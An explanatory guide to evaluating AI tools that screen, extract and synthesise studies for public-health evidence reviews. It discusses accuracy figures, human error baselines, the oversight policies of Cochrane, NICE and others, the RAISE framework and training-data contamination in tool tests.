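# How to Judge AI Tools That Draft Evidence Reviews for Public-Health Experts

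## How an evidence review is made and where AI enters it

Evidence synthesis is research that uses stated methods to find, appraise and combine the existing studies on a question. Its most rigorous common form is the systematic review, in which a team follows a written protocol, searches the literature in full and documents its decisions. In a rapid review, the team simplifies some steps, for example by using one reviewer where a systematic review uses two. Vaccine committees and guideline panels rely on such reviews when they decide what to tell the public, and often wait a long time for them. A typical medical review takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*.

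Developers now offer AI tools for most of this work. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reviews 222 articles that evaluated such tools, published from January 2021 to early 2025, and counts 65 distinct products. About 62 percent of the articles dealt with screening titles and abstracts, 26 percent with extracting data and 19 percent with searching. Only nine reported how much time or work a tool saved, and only one used a randomised design, so the articles give little idea of how the tools perform in a working review.

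### One question, from protocol to recommendation

Before searching for studies, the review team turns its question into eligibility criteria. If the question is whether a COVID-19 booster dose reduces hospital admission in older adults, the criteria specify which people, vaccine, comparison, outcome and kinds of study qualify. The team records these criteria and its planned analyses in the protocol.

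The choice of comparator alone can change the answer. The European study *Comparison of two methods for the estimation of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* compared people who had had a first booster with people whose primary course was at least 168 days earlier. For those aged 80 and over, it estimated 23 percent effectiveness against hospitalisation in late 2022 (95% confidence interval −4 to 42). A Beijing study, *Effectiveness of Inactivated COVID-19 Vaccination Against COVID-19–Related Hospitalization and Severe Outcomes*, compared vaccinated people in the same age group with unvaccinated people and estimated 63.5 to 79.4 percent for a full course plus booster. Different vaccines and populations explain some of the gap, but the studies also answered different questions, and a protocol that specifies only "booster effectiveness" would include both. Given the review question, a language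 model can draft criteria and list ambiguities like this one, but a person still has to decide how to resolve them.

An information specialist then writes a search string, a list of terms joined by AND and OR, for each database. A language model can draft the string, and some products run the search themselves and return papers. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M library, warned in The New Republic that such tools do not have access to all the databases, although their users may think they have searched everything. Searches are hard to reproduce even without AI. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, had two specialists rerun the searches of ten published reviews. The original reviewers had reported how many records they found for 43 of the searches. One specialist's count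 differed from theirs by more than 10 percent in 25 of those searches, and the other's did in 21.

Screening means deciding which records meet the criteria, first from titles and abstracts and then from the full text of those that remain. A tool receives the records, along with the criteria or a reviewer's earlier decisions, and returns a score or a verdict on each. Some records are hard to judge quickly. *Effect of the 2022 COVID-19 booster vaccination campaign* reports an English study of 50-year-olds whose main outcome combines emergency attendance, unplanned hospitalisation and death. Whether 50 counts as "older", and whether that outcome counts as hospital admission, depends on what the review team meant when it wrote the protocol.

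In data extraction, the reviewer or the tool receives a full paper and a list of fields, and returns a filled-in table. One paper can contain many numbers that could fill the same cell, so a tool can copy a number accurately but choose the wrong one. A study of adults with immune-mediated disease, *Association between SARS-CoV-2 booster vaccination and hospitalisation and/or death due to COVID-19*, gives odds ratios of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.20 for one, two and three booster doses. It also converts them into effectiveness (one minus the odds ratio, so 44, 71 and 80 percent) and repeats the odds ratios under three statistical models.

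The next step is to judge the risk of bias, which is how far a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. In booster studies, the usual worry is that people who accept a booster differ in health from those who do not. A language model receives the paper and a set of signalling questions, and returns a proposed rating with reasons.

If the studies are similar enough, the team pools them in a meta-analysis. The simplest form is a weighted average, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where yᵢ is the effect in study i and the weight wᵢ is one divided by that effect's variance, so more precise studies count for more. The team also reports I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. Ordinary statistical software does this arithmetic, but an AI tool may choose the inputs or write the code.

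The team then rates the certainty of evidence for each outcome, usually with the GRADE method, on a scale from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as risk of bias, imprecision or disagreement between studies. At this stage, a language model receives the results table and returns a suggested rating and a draft conclusion. A panel then decides what to recommend, also weighing harms, cost and supply. For example, the panel might start from the conclusion that boosters probably reduce admissions and recommend offering one to everyone over 75 each autumn.

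### Classifiers, language models and agents

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort records into categories. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces health reviews, built one that picks out randomised trials during abstract screening. Other classifiers learn from a reviewer's decisions as the review goes on. A classifier returns a label or a probability and can do only the task it learned.

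A large language model such as ChatGPT needs no training for the specific task. The user describes the job in plain words, and the same model can screen studies, extract data and write the review. It can also fabricate data or references, and it may select different studies when given the same query twice.

A multi-step agent chains many model calls, each working on the output of the one before, and may go from question to finished text without human involvement. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) mentions a preprint whose authors reported that their tool had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days.

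Harasgama and colleagues found no study that compared traditional machine-learning tools with tools based on large language models, so it is unclear which type works better.

### Reading a two-by-two table

Researchers test a screening tool against a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as correct. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* describes a small test of the tool ISLaR, run by its developers. Human reviewers and the tool each screened 160 abstracts.

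| | Reviewers included | Reviewers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool included** | 107 | 17 |
| **Tool excluded** | 12 | 24 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that the tool finds, here 107 of 119, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes, here 24 of 41, or 0.59. Precision is the share of the records it selects that are relevant, here 107 of 124, or 0.86.

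The 17 surplus records add an afternoon of reading. The 12 lost records are the more serious error, because no later stage recovers them unless someone goes looking. The precision figure is also higher than the tool would usually achieve, because three quarters of these abstracts were relevant, which almost never happens in practice. If 55 of 1,000 records were relevant, a more usual proportion, the tool would select about 440 records at the same sensitivity and specificity. Only about 50 of those would be relevant, so precision would drop to 11 percent.

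The reference standard is also uncertain in places. The human reviewers disagreed on 22 abstracts, and another researcher had to settle the disagreements. Six of the tool's 29 errors were on those 22 abstracts.

### Drafts and decisions

An AI tool's output is a draft if a person can inspect and reject it before it takes effect, and an autonomous decision if it takes effect unchecked. The same wording can be either. For example, "exclude, participants too young" is a draft if a reviewer reads it beside the abstract before the record is removed, and a decision if the tool removes the record without that check.

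Much actual use falls somewhere in between. Some tools only sort the records so that those most likely to be relevant come first, and the reviewer still judges every one. But if the team stops reading after 3,000 of 10,000 records, the sorting has in effect excluded the other 7,000. In Cochrane's Screen4Me service, machine learning and an online crowd share the screening, so records can be excluded before the review's authors see them. Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues evaluated the service in *Citation screening using crowdsourcing and machine learning produced accurate results*.

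Another partly automated arrangement pairs the tool with one human screener. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, five teams did this with a classifier, and a second person resolved the conflicts, which arose on 8 percent of abstracts. The classifier rated only 2 percent of abstracts as relevant, while the reference review had included 10 percent. A classifier that rejects nearly everything will match almost any human exclusion, right or wrong, so the second person rarely checks those exclusions.

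Gartlehner and colleagues suggest a safer division of work for rapid reviews, in which software rechecks the abstracts that a single reviewer has excluded. The tool can only propose putting records back, so its mistakes may add reading time but don't exclude studies.

Agents raise a harder problem because they may exclude thousands of studies hours before an expert sees the draft. Although the expert can correct every sentence in the draft, she can't object to the omission of a study she has never heard of.

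### How often people get it wrong

Judging AI tools requires a human baseline. For screening, the best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. They assigned 100 abstracts each to 280 people on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers, on either a drug topic or a public-health topic. After a training exercise, the participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, which the researchers checked against two published systematic reviews. Single reviewers missed 13 percent of relevant studies (sensitivity 86.6 percent, 95% confidence interval 80.6 to 91.2), while pairs missed 3 percent (97.5 percent, 95.1 to 98.8). Pairs also kept more irrelevant records (specificity was 68.7 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for single reviewers), as one would expect if a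 single vote is enough to keep a record.

If two screeners' misses were unrelated, a pair would miss 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8 percent. The observed 2.5 percent is compatible with that, but there is reason to think misses cluster, because an uninformative abstract can mislead both screeners. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, describe a review in which dual screening wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications, all of which had uninformative titles and abstracts.

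The trial's participants were volunteers, and experienced reviewers may do better. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt et al., 2019) excluded evaluations of students and novices. In the 23 single screenings that remained, reviewers missed a median of 5 percent of studies, with a range of 0 to 58 percent.

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a different measure, an error rate of 10.76 percent across 25 reviews and 139,467 records. The team counted every decision that disagreed with the final list of included studies, so the rate covers wrong inclusions as well as wrong exclusions. Reviewers sent 18 percent of records on to full text and kept 5.5 percent, so more than half of the errors must have been harmless over-inclusion. Wang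 and colleagues argue that a tool with an error rate similar to a person's could serve as one member of a screening pair, which is reasonable if its errors are of the same kind.

Data extraction goes wrong at least as often. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found six studies of these errors. In one, error rates ranged from 8 to 42 percent depending on the outcome and the review, and the highest rates came from choosing a different result rather than miscopying one. In another, extractors got about a quarter of items wrong regardless of experience. A later and much larger check, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), found errors in 17 percent of 10,386 items.

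Gartlehner and colleagues write that up to half of the data elements people extract contain errors, and cite Mathes and colleagues among their sources. But in the Mathes paper, 50 percent is the share of reviews with at least one error, which is a much milder finding. For AI tools, Gartlehner and colleagues cite a range of 4 to 31 percent incorrect extractions, with a median of 14 percent. That overlaps with the human range, but the figures come from different papers, tasks and definitions of error.

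### How an error reaches the public

Each stage uses the previous stage's output mostly without checking it. In the booster review, a loose protocol combines two different comparisons in one average. If the search misses a database or screening wrongly excludes a cohort study, the average includes only the remaining studies, and the finished chart doesn't show that anything is missing. A lenient risk-of-bias rating can raise the rating for certainty of evidence, and a panel that reads "high certainty" may recommend a dose for every older adult when the evidence supported a more cautious recommendation.

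An error in data extraction can make evidence look more consistent than it is. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a meta-analysis that swapped the hospital admissions of the two arms of one trial. The error changed the pooled risk ratio only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73, but it lowered I², a measure of disagreement between studies, from 46 percent to 0. Under GRADE, such disagreement is a reason to lower certainty in the evidence.

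Many errors don't change a review's conclusions. When Hamilton and colleagues repeated the full-text screening, extraction and calculations of ten meta-analyses, eight results differed from the original by more than 10 percent in the estimate or the width of its confidence interval. Only one changed in statistical significance, and that was because of the replicators' own mistake. However, they had picked well-reported reviews. They also cite an examination of 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Those meta-analyses had omitted 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. Correcting these mistakes and 80 extraction errors reversed the statistical significance of four results.

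Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced the effect of retracted trials on systematic reviews and guidelines. They started from 1,330 retracted trials, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled them, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without them. Statistical significance changed in 16.0 percent and the direction of the effect in 8.4 percent. The retracted trials had distorted the conclusions of 68 of the reviews, and those 68 were used in 157 guideline documents. A retracted trial is a different fault from an AI tool's misreading, but both reach a guideline panel through the pooled estimate. The effect of retracted trials was greater in meta-analyses with fewer studies to dilute it. The odds that the effect changed direction were 2.6 times as high in a meta-analysis of 10 studies as in one of 20 or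 more. A review of a new booster, with only a handful of cohort studies, would have even less data to dilute a mistake.

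## Why the output is treated as a draft

The organisations that publish evidence reviews allow authors to use AI, but hold them responsible for whatever it produces. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint policy in November 2025. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI.

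Authors also carry the burden of proof, and may use a tool if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They need evidence that the tool works and reasons to expect it to work on their topic. The closer the test material is to the new review, the more confident they can be. A tool tested only on English-language papers may do worse when much of the evidence is in Chinese. Authors who remain unsure may need to pilot the tool on their own review, and they should consider who will use the findings and how much error those users can tolerate. Flemyng and colleagues set no accuracy threshold.

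Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is. They generally don't have to declare AI help with spelling and grammar.

The joint policy also calls for human oversight, but it doesn't require a person to check every output. Flemyng and colleagues describe weighing the risks and benefits, which authors do while planning the review, as the foundation of that oversight. On this reading, a team could test a classifier, decide that it misses few enough studies, and let it exclude records without anyone reading them. Cochrane's Screen4Me service already allows something close to this.

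### The stricter rule for rapid reviews

Two weeks later, the Cochrane Rapid Reviews Methods Group published a stricter position. Gartlehner and colleagues tell authors not to use AI to fully automate a rapid review or any step of one. They also require a human reviewer to verify all AI outputs and make the final decisions.

The stricter rule applies to rapid reviews, even though they already accept shortcuts and Gartlehner and colleagues expect rapid-review teams to adopt time-saving tools sooner than others. A rapid review has often already given up its second reviewer, so if a tool replaced the remaining one, nobody would look at the record. The group therefore encourages authors to use AI as an additional check on a person working alone.

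Taken literally, the rule removes most of the time that AI could save in screening, because someone has to read the abstract to verify an exclusion, and that is the work the tool was supposed to save. Gartlehner and colleagues accept that AI checks can mean extra effort, and leave reviewers to decide whether they have the resources for it.

### What guideline and health-technology bodies accept

Health technology assessment judges whether a health service should pay for a drug, device or other treatment. The agencies that do it receive much of their evidence from manufacturers and outside research groups, so they set out in their AI policies what they will accept. England's agency is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Under NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), an organisation that submits evidence remains accountable for all of it, and AI must add to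 human involvement without replacing it, which NICE explains as having "a capable and informed human in the loop". Submitters should use AI only where they can show it adds value, and should present more explainable methods first if those might be good enough.

NICE had not revised this policy by August 2026. Its remark that data extraction with language models is less well established than screening is therefore two years old and may not hold for newer models.

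The policy covers evidence that others submit, and NICE's plans for its own work go further. NICE reports in its 2026/27 plan that it is adopting AI across its processes. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026), a slide presentation by a NICE associate director, describes a future that includes multi-step agents "trusted to perform without human intervention", for example to carry out a literature review from start to finish. This is an aspiration, not a policy, but it suggests that some people at NICE see the present rule as temporary.

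Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts all of NICE's positions with minor changes. In July 2026 the agency added guidance on a related task, using AI to extract variables from unstructured health data. The agency thinks AI should not yet replace established methods that can produce reliable results, according to a summary by the law firm Smart & Biggar, *Canada's Drug Agency guidance document on use of AI methods*.

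Bodies that write clinical guidelines take a similar position in more general terms. In *Guidelines International Network*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose eight principles that guideline developers can apply with some flexibility, including accountability, advance planning and evaluation. *AI in Guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), describes a 2026 workshop of about 70 guideline developers, researchers and partner organisations. Participants wanted AI to assist with structured, rules-based tasks and not to replace expert judgement.

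These bodies agree, but they didn't all reach their views independently. Canada's agency adapted NICE's text. Nine of the joint statement's 13 authors also helped write RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), the guidance the statement endorses, and two of the 13 also signed the rapid-review position. The case for treating AI output as a draft therefore has to rest more on its reasons than on the number of organisations that endorse it.

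### Four reasons for keeping a person in charge

A person must answer for the result. If a vaccine committee recommends a booster based on a wrong estimate, the health ministry needs someone who can explain and correct it. An AI tool can't be held to account for its errors, as Gartlehner and colleagues point out. But a person can answer for results without rechecking each one. The director of a hospital laboratory does this for thousands of blood tests, because she knows how the machines were calibrated and how often they fail. Whoever answers for an AI tool's drafts needs the same kind of knowledge about the tool. Whether they must also check each draft depends on how reliable the tool is.

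The reliability of AI tools currently varies widely. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use in Evidence Synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reviewed tests of generative AI. According to Gartlehner and colleagues, the review found that AI tools made incorrect inclusion decisions in 0 to 29 percent of cases during screening, with a median of 10 percent. The extraction error rates given earlier, 4 to 31 percent with a median of 14, come from the same review. At those rates, a tool extracting 500 data items would make between 20 and 155 errors. A team can't plan its checking around the median if it doesn't know where in the range its own review will fall.

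In screening, an "incorrect inclusion decision" normally means that the tool included an irrelevant study. If Clark and colleagues used the phrase that way, the range of 0 to 29 percent doesn't measure how often tools discard relevant ones.

The figures are also old for this technology. Clark and colleagues published in 2025, so their paper can't cover models released since. Gartlehner and colleagues cite other tests from the period, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI released those models in 2023 or 2024.

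Some steps require value judgements as well as accuracy. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation* (Chehab, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a language model proposed questions for a guideline. It produced 22 relevant questions, including 11 the panel had not thought of, and the panel prioritised 4 of those 11. The model gave the panel more questions to choose from, but the panel had to decide which mattered most to patients and clinicians.

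Chehab and colleagues also describe an American algorithm that ranked patients by need for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients typically incurred lower costs because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm ranked them below healthier white patients. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved this, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A review team faces a similar choice when it decides which outcomes to measure or which comparison answers the question. But this reason for treating the output as a draft applies to only some of the work, since copying the number of participants from a table involves no value judgement.

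A doctor who misreads a study may harm her own patients, but an error in national guidance can affect everyone over 75. NICE applies the same logic when it classes the use of AI to estimate treatment effects as higher-risk, because such estimates can be very influential. If all review teams use the same model, it may also make the same mistake in every review. Separate human teams tend to make different mistakes, so a later review may expose an earlier one's error.

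### The case for letting the tool finish the job

Waiting for people to check a draft also harms patients, who go without better advice in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose that a sound booster recommendation would prevent 50 hospital admissions a week, that checking the draft takes four weeks, and that acting on a wrong conclusion would cause 5,000 admissions. The delay would lead to about 200 admissions, so checking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a wrong conclusion by more than 4 percentage points (200 divided by 5,000). In a country twice the size, both harms would double and the threshold would stay the same. The number of people public-health guidance reaches is therefore not a sufficient reason for caution.

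*Automation of Systematic Reviews With Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Cao, Arora and colleagues, makes the boldest claim for speed. Their tool, otto-SR, uses language models to carry out a review without human involvement. According to Gartlehner and colleagues, it reportedly reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. If a tool can do that reliably, a health agency could refresh its evidence every week, and a rule that makes it wait for human checks could lead to deaths.

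Human checkers make mistakes too. Single reviewers missed 13 percent of relevant studies in the randomised trial of abstract screening, and published reviews contain many extraction errors. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight is fallible but make it their core principle. A critic could say they are protecting a method that nobody would approve if it were new.

Human checks might even make a very good tool worse. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. After her check, the error rate is:

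*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the tool's errors but wrongly changes 3 percent of its correct answers. If the tool gets 14 percent of items wrong, the median from Clark and colleagues, her check lowers the error rate to about 10 percent. If a better tool gets only 2 percent wrong, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 4 percent.

There is also more research than people can check. Chen, She and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking bias in the evidence ecosystem*, ran an AI agent on 311,751 meta-analyses to look for weaknesses such as low statistical power. A person who spent ten minutes on each and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about 29 years. Without unchecked AI assessments, a body of research this large would usually not be assessed at all.

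Finally, the evidence against autonomy comes largely from models that companies have since replaced. The 222 evaluations that Harasgama and colleagues collected end in early 2025. Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, but the models they compared included three from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Poor results from such models are weak evidence that current ones would fail.

### How far the case for autonomy goes

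Even if the otto-SR claim is entirely correct, it supports less than it first appears to. Cochrane's reviewers had already chosen the questions for those 12 reviews, so reproducing them tests whether a tool can carry out a plan, not whether it can make a good one. Published reviews can also be wrong, so when the tool disagrees with one, someone has to go back to the studies to find out where the error is. Some of the reviews may also have been in the models' training data, which could make reproducing them easier than answering a new question.

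Twelve reviews are also too few to establish that serious errors are rare. Even if all 12 had been free of serious error, a tool with a true serious-error rate of 22 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of producing that result (0.78 to the twelfth power). Ruling out a rate above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 reviews in a row without a serious error. Human teams haven't passed such a test either, so the small sample is a reason to run larger comparisons and doesn't show that people are safer.

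Chen and colleagues call their agent a tool for triage, which flags work for people to examine, and don't claim that it can replace experts. The agent read only abstracts, which often leave out the details needed to judge a meta-analysis. Triage is a sensible use of unchecked output, provided nobody treats the absence of a flag as proof of quality.

A team can reduce the risk that reviewers spoil correct answers by requiring a reviewer to find the passage in the original paper before she changes anything, and by asking a second person to settle any disagreement between her and the tool. These steps would lower *f* and probably raise *c*. But if the tool's error rate on a task became so low that even careful reviewers raised it, the team should stop checking that task item by item.

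### What better models would change

Better models would mainly weaken the argument based on unreliable performance, and only if their worst results improved along with the average. A tool that usually gets 2 percent of items wrong but occasionally gets 25 percent wrong still needs checking if the team can't tell in advance which reviews will have the higher error rate. Routine tasks with a clear right answer, such as identifying randomised trials or copying sample sizes, are likely to be the first where testing could justify using the tool's output unchecked.

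A newer model probably performs better than its predecessor, but it still needs its own tests because it may fail on different studies. Under the joint policy, authors should justify a tool with evidence about its performance. If the published tests cover only older models, authors must either use a model that is probably worse or test the current one themselves. Testing the current model is usually better for the review, though a small team may struggle to find the time.

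Someone would still need to be accountable, but that would require less routine checking. With a well-tested tool, the responsible person could monitor its error rate and investigate unusual cases, much as the laboratory director does. The joint policy could allow this, but the rapid-review group would have to change its rule. Gartlehner and colleagues plan to review their position regularly as the evidence develops. They also call fully autonomous evidence synthesis a distant prospect, which is hard to defend as a forecast because most of the evidence concerns models that have since been replaced.

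Greater accuracy would do little to settle value judgements. Sonabend-Friend's presentation mentions models that represent several perspectives and simulate a committee. Such a model might correctly predict how a panel would weigh fewer hospital admissions against more side effects, but the public has not authorised it to make that choice, and a real panel can change its mind after hearing from patients. A simulation could help the panel prepare, for example by finding objections its members had overlooked.

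Repeated errors would also remain a danger. If a model is wrong half as often but ten times as many reviews rely on it, more reviews will contain its errors than before. Agencies could reduce this risk by using different models for different reviews, or by having people redo a sample of reviews from scratch.

### Why a signature is not a check

If an organisation tries to satisfy all these concerns by having an expert sign the finished review, the error rate stays the same if she signs without examining the work. She corrects none of the tool's errors and makes none of its correct answers wrong, so *c* and *f* in the formula above are both zero. If her signature takes a week to obtain, the public waits a week longer for no added protection.

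An expert's name on the review doesn't provide real accountability. Suppose an agent screened 5,000 records and kept 60. An expert who reads only those 60 studies and the draft before signing takes responsibility for 4,940 exclusions she has never seen. If a journalist later asks why the review left out a large trial, she can't explain the decision.

The agent may also have made value judgements while preparing the draft. If it picked the wrong comparison group for the booster question, the draft can describe that comparison accurately and still not answer what the committee asked. An expert who sees only the final text may not notice, especially because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking.

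NICE's "capable and informed" is a better standard. A capable reviewer knows the subject and the methods well enough to recognise an error. To be informed, she needs access to the excluded records, the original papers and the choices the agent made. She also needs enough time, and the authority to reject the draft even when a committee is waiting for it.

This kind of check takes a lot of time, but often much less than doing the whole review by hand. At 30 seconds per abstract, reading the 4,940 excluded records would take about 41 hours, or roughly one working week, while a typical review takes 10 to 14 months. A team that can't spare the week could publish the result as a provisional list of studies and leave the conclusions until someone has checked the exclusions.

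## Choosing a tool and setting pass marks before the test

Before testing an AI tool, a review team should decide how well the tool has to perform. Otherwise, a team that spends a month setting up a tool and then learns that it finds 88 percent of relevant studies will be tempted to call 88 percent enough. The right pass mark depends mostly on the decision the review will inform.

### What the decision can tolerate

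Suppose a health ministry uses the same screening tool for two projects. Its research office wants a map of the literature on COVID-19 boosters, showing which vaccines and age groups researchers have studied. Its vaccine committee wants to know whether to recommend a booster to everyone over 75. In both projects, the tool finds 90 percent of the relevant studies.

If the map should contain 200 studies, the tool will miss about 20. Topics with many studies will still look well covered. The main danger is a false gap, where the tool misses the only study on a topic and the office pays for research that already exists. The grant applicant would probably find the earlier study before any money was spent, though.

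The answer to the committee's question might rest on only eight cohort studies. If a tool has 90 percent sensitivity and its misses are unrelated, the chance that it misses at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. At 97.5 percent sensitivity, which pairs of human screeners reached in the randomised trial on Cochrane Crowd, the chance is 18 percent. Missing one study could change the pooled estimate and, with it, the advice to everyone over 75. A sensitivity of 90 percent is good enough for the map, but it is too low for the recommendation unless someone checks the studies the tool excluded.

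Later checks lower the mark that the tool itself has to reach. Let *s* be the tool's sensitivity and *r* the share of its missed studies that people later recover, for example by reading the exclusions or searching reference lists. The final sensitivity is *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*. To reach a target *T*, the tool needs:

*s* ≥ (*T* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

For a target of finding 97.5 percent of relevant studies, the tool itself must find 97.5 percent if nobody checks its work, 95 percent if checks recover half of the studies it misses, and 90 percent if they recover three quarters. The team needs evidence for *r*, the share of missed studies that the checks recover, because an optimistic guess lowers the pass mark without making the review any safer.

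The deadline matters because it determines what the tool would replace. In an outbreak, a committee that must decide in five days might otherwise get a review screened by one person. Single screeners in the same trial found about 87 percent of relevant studies, so a tool that finds 90 percent could be an improvement. For a routine review, the same tool would be worse than two people with months to screen.

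The same reasoning applies to wrong numbers. A wrong average age puts a study in the wrong column of the map, while a wrong count of hospital admissions can change the estimate the committee sees. A pass mark for data extraction should therefore separate errors that could change the result from harmless ones.

Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, advise teams to set the acceptable level of performance according to the potential impact of errors and the degree of human oversight. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, apply this to a living (continually updated) systematic review of public-health measures against the effects of climate change. The review informs national policy, and its team has little time. If the tool performs well enough, it may make the screening decisions on titles and abstracts, provided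 it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. Otherwise, it may only make suggestions.

### The responsible handover framework

RAISE 3, the last of the three RAISE papers, covers choosing and using a tool. Its latest version, the fourth, came out in March 2026. It contains the responsible handover framework, a set of questions in five areas for a team to work through before it accepts a tool from a developer. Flemyng and Lenkewitz list the main questions.

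The team first asks whether the developer has defined the tool's intended use and benefit, whether these match the task, and whether the planned human oversight is adequate. For a language model, it also asks whether the model version and prompts have been recorded. A platform may contain one AI system for screening and another for extraction, and RAISE 3 calls for assessing each separately.

Next, the team examines the training and test data. A tool tested on drug trials may perform poorly on booster studies, most of which are observational. The team also looks for gaps in language, geography and dates, and checks that the developer kept the training data separate from the test data.

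The third area is performance. The team asks whether anyone has published a validation study in enough detail for others to repeat, whether the study used suitable measures, whether the results meet the team's own pass mark, and whether performance could change over time. A language model's performance also depends on the prompt. According to Cochrane, RAISE's second paper treats writing a prompt as building an AI tool. A published test of a developer's prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well the team's own prompt will perform.

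The fourth area is usability, which includes the team's skills, the training and support available, and the cost. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes a 2022 survey of 253 people who work on reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. It found that 89 percent had used an automation tool, but users often abandoned the tools. The biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a given tool performed.

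Finally, the team reads the terms of use. It checks copyright, data protection, the developer's conflicts of interest, and whether the developer may train models on papers the team uploads.

A team can stop at any point. In June 2026, Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, listed reasons to do so:

- The tool has no published validation in a relevant context, or nobody could repeat the validation.
- The performance claims rest only on the developer's own studies or on weak methods.
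- Using the tool would break the law or an organisation's policy.
- The developer can reuse uploaded content for training and offers no opt-out.
- People can't monitor or audit what the tool does.
- The developer is unresponsive or secretive.
- The risks are too serious for the team to reduce.

These are prompts for judgement, because if every team rejected every tool that lacked an independent, published validation, nobody could use a new model until it was nearly obsolete. The framework lets teams use promising tools with gaps in their evidence, provided they carry out extra checks. Asking the developer for missing information can also help, since Flemyng reports that some developers published theirs after Cochrane contacted them.

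### RAISE's recommendation levels

RAISE 3 also rates types of tool for particular review tasks. Cochrane reproduces the five levels and part of the table that applies them.

| Level | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, while allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has checked it, usually by reading all of it |
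| Requires validation within the review | Use the output if a test inside the same review shows adequate performance, for example similar to people's |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Use the output for ideas, or in addition to the established method |
| Not acceptable for use | Don't rely on the output |

The level depends on the task as well as the tool. Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds papers from a plain-language question, is acceptable for a first look at the literature, but RAISE 3 says teams should not use such assistants for any formal evidence retrieval. The research office could use Elicit to sketch its map, but the vaccine committee's review would still need a conventional search.

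When a language model suggests review questions or drafts a protocol, a person needs to check its output. AI used for screening, data extraction or quality assessment generally needs to be validated within the review, according to Flemyng and Lenkewitz. The team does this with a study within a review (SWAR), an experiment on methods inside a real review. For example, two people might screen 1,000 randomly chosen records without seeing the tool's output, then compare their decisions with it. If the tool reaches the pass mark set in the protocol, the team uses it to screen the remaining records.

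Verification can catch errors in a particular output, while validation estimates how often the tool goes wrong. A team that relies on validation accepts the errors that remain in the outputs nobody reads. Flemyng says that teams using language models must currently do one or the other, because the models' inner workings are poorly understood.

### When the model may have seen the answers

Developers often test a tool on published reviews because the answers are already available. But the language model may have been trained on those reviews, a problem researchers call training-data contamination. Cochrane reviews, for example, list the studies they included, many of those they excluded, and the data they extracted. A model trained on this text could reproduce the reviewers' decisions even if it couldn't make similar ones on a new topic.

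Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare it to an exam in which one medical student scores 95 percent after seeing a leaked copy and another scores 68 percent without seeing one. The first student's mark is weak evidence of how much medicine he knows.

Suppose a test contains 100 relevant studies and the model has memorized 60 of them from the published review. It finds all 60, plus 80 percent of the other 40, which is 32 studies. It therefore scores 92 percent, but it would find only 80 percent of the relevant studies for a new review.

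Having already seen a published review can only raise a model's score, so a poor score is still informative. A model that fails even though it may have seen the answers will probably do no better on a new question.

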